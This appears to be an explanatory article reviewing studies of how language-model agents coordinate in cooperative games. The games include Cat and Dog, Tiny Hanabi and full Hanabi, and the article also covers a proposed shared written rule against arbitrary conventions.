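In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. It considered the guaranteed 5 points but switched the light on for "cat", pairing an action with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light as an active warning and guessed "dog" without ever considering declining.

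Hayler and colleagues prompted each text agent 100 times from the same position to see how it usually plays. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the safe solution, removing the wall as Alice and declining as Bob when they saw only a light. The GPT models removed the wall more often when the light was described as red or blue instead of on or off, although the payoffs were the same.

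### Playing with a copy

A model that always prefers the same code can safely use that code with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues told the text agents that their partner was an identical instance of the same model, and Gemini 3 Pro used its code successfully. GPT-5.2 also behaved as if it had a consistent code, but it did not. Its rate of removing the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%, and it instead switched the light on for both animals, which not even a perfect copy could interpret.

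Copies can also do badly when they are allowed to talk. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a study of 32 models solving mazes, models that did well alone did worse when working with an identical copy.

Code agents show the same problem more clearly. In the four games below, the two halves of one program nearly always work well together, but separate programs written by the same model sometimes do not. The table gives average scores over five models.

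| Game | Both seats from one program | Same model, separate programs | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ten rounds of Cat and Dog, with neutral labels | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetrical version | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

In Cat and Dog, separate programs by Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 10 together, while separate programs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.50. Each figure comes from only three pairs of programs, but the results show that using the same model does not guarantee a shared convention.

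### When words help

The same habit helps in one version of Tiny Hanabi and hurts in the other. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. The second player sees that move and replies. If both play B, they earn 8 points whatever the cards are. To earn 10 every time, the first player has to use A and C to show which card they hold.

In the symmetrical version either code works, and the models nearly always paired A with 1 and C with 2. Methods that cannot use the names of cards and moves would take the safe 8 points, so using the names earned the models about a point and a half more. In the original version, only the opposite code always earns 10. Some models used it and others kept to alphabetical order. Different models playing together averaged 6.48 points, less than they would have earned by always playing B.

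Alphabetical order is also an unreliable way to agree on a code. In Cat and Dog, some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant "cat". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which reversed the code. A partner given the description in German would put *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat).

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested how well models agree on an answer when nothing but the words distinguishes the options. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. If $m_j$ of $n$ players choose option $j$, the chance that two randomly chosen players agree is

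$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. Asking for the most culturally relevant option raised the models to human level or above.

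These results are compatible with the failures in Cat and Dog. A player who has to match a stranger's answer has no safe alternative, so any shared sense of what stands out is useful. In Cat and Dog, the same intuition is worth following only if it is right more than 75% of the time.

Players who agree on what stands out can also fail to coordinate when they need to do different things. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) separates games where players must choose the same action from those where they must take different roles. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, which is of the second type, two players must swap ends of a tunnel that has room for only one of them in the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right waits, while in GPT-5.2's program that player goes first. When the two programs are paired, either both players wait or both try to enter, depending on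 which program controls which player.

### A shared written rule

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents the same short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, much as developers might agree on a learning rule. The text instructs each agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and to check whether an equivalent signalling code would work just as well and whether the players could swap roles.

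They tested the rule with text agents in nine small games, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. The table shows results for seven of these games before and after adding the rule. A failure is a score at or below a threshold set for each game.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, failures | Grok 4.1 Fast, mean score | GPT-5.2, failures | GPT-5.2, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | −0.75 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% | 4.50 → 5.00 |
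| Ten rounds, neutral labels | 4% → 0% | 95.80 → 50.00 | 16% → 0% | 82.71 → 50.00 |
| Ten rounds, scrambled signals | 8% → 4% | 82.01 → 49.64 | 14% → 2% | 76.95 → 49.91 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 7.38 → 8.22 | 10% → 18% | 8.92 → 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetrical | 21% → 3% | 7.80 → 7.78 | 20% → 13% | 7.88 → 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | −149.69 → −15.86 | 10% → 10% | −13.00 → −13.72 |
| Matrix Game | 34% → 3% | 0.62 → 0.97 | 22% → 16% | 0.78 → 0.84 |

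(In Brittle Bridge, the players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. In the Matrix Game, they must settle on the same high-paying cell of a large table.)

Hayler and colleagues call the failure rates without the rule high in seven of the nine games, because they expect almost no failures in games this simple. In the other two, the tunnel and a lever game with scrambled numbers, the failure rate was at most 2%. The rule reduced failures in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

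GPT-5.2's mean score rose in only two of the five games where it failed less often. The largest losses came in the ten-round games, where players can form a code as they go. Bob can decline in the first round for 0.5 points, find out afterwards what Alice's signal meant, and guess correctly in the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. With the rule, the agents kept giving up points for certainty and earned about 50. The failure rate doesn't reflect this loss because the threshold is 49.5, just below what the safe option earns. Agents trained with off-belief learning would be similarly cautious.

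Caution can also cause deadlock. In Brittle Bridge, the rule stopped Grok 4.1 Fast's damaging collapses, but its copies more often got stuck waiting for each other to cross first.

The rule helped code agents in Cat and Dog, where the average score between different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, and in the game with the red arrow, but hardly anywhere else. The Cat and Dog result is limited evidence for a general principle, because a rule against replaceable signalling codes is close to a statement of that game's solution.

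Hayler and colleagues then used a program to search for a better rule. GPT-5.4 proposed changes, and the program kept those that improved results for separate code agents built on Grok 4.1 Fast in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The resulting one-sentence rule tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid those that depend on one unstated reason. It worked better than the handwritten rule when Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent, and it brought modest gains when different models played together as code agents.

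### A smaller Hanabi

Neither rule improved the text agents' scores in a version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens and one life. The agents scored well below the 7.7 points out of 9 that high-entropy self-play reaches. Most failures happened because an agent assumed a convention that its partner did not follow.

In one game, a yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held another yellow 1, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1, and had just drawn a playable red 1. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to get the red card played, but the hint pointed at both cards. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would not hint a useless card, so it took both cards to be playable and chose the older one, the yellow 1. The pair lost its only life and scored zero.

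Human players call the assumption that every hinted card should eventually be played the Good Touch Principle. The convention is common, so GPT-5.2's reading might have worked with a human partner, but Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint without following it. A rule against arbitrary conventions is probably less useful in Hanabi than in Cat and Dog, because Hanabi has no equivalent of removing the wall and a player who avoids every ambiguous hint gives up much of the game's communication.

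### Newer models

Later models do not consistently do better. Hayler and colleagues measured how often three of these models removed the wall in Cat and Dog at different reasoning settings.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three models, especially Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe move far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning lowered the average score of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, from 3.23 to 0.86, because it became more likely to assume a code that its partner did not share.

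The researchers also paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination. Without the rule, the 16 pairings averaged 3.3 points. Adding examples of good coordination from other games raised the average to 4.3, but two pairings still averaged −1. With the handwritten rule, every pairing scored exactly 5. Each pairing played only five games, so the individual averages are unreliable, but the uniform result with the rule is hard to attribute to chance.

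Hayler and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models available in December 2026. Earlier models had mixed results, so predicting how these four would do is risky.

### Language models in full Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models in full Hanabi with two to five players, using ten fixed shuffles for each team size. Almost all their teams consisted of copies. They compared three set-ups:

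- "Watson" gives the model the current state of the game and what the hints have directly revealed.
- "Sherlock" adds a list of what each card could still be, along with strategy advice and instructions to calculate probabilities.
- "Mycroft" makes the model keep its own notes from turn to turn.

The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, even though teams kept their points after losing all their lives. When the models kept their own notes instead of receiving the list, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 points lower. Even the best models' averages are well below the 20.92 points that level-1 off-belief agents average in two-player games by taking hints at face value. The models could therefore have scored many more points by using grounded information better, so unfamiliar conventions cannot be their only problem.

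In the only test of mixed teams, a single Grok-3-mini played with one to four copies of o4-mini. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Ramesh and colleagues contrast this with the collapse of self-play agents in cross-play, but they call the evidence preliminary. It covers one pair of models, both using the same set-up, and both were weak enough that clashing conventions may have mattered less than ordinary mistakes. A stronger test would pair several good models that their developers had prepared separately, and would report how often the teams lose all their lives.

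Dizdarević and colleagues ran a harder test, pairing DeepSeek-R1 with their human proxies and counting bombed-out games as zero. In two-player games, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when it was given the H-Group conventions used by the humans the proxies imitate. The median with the conventions was still zero, so at least half of those games were lost, and the rest must have averaged at least 19.8 points. With three players, the conventions raised the average only from 14.38 to 14.62.
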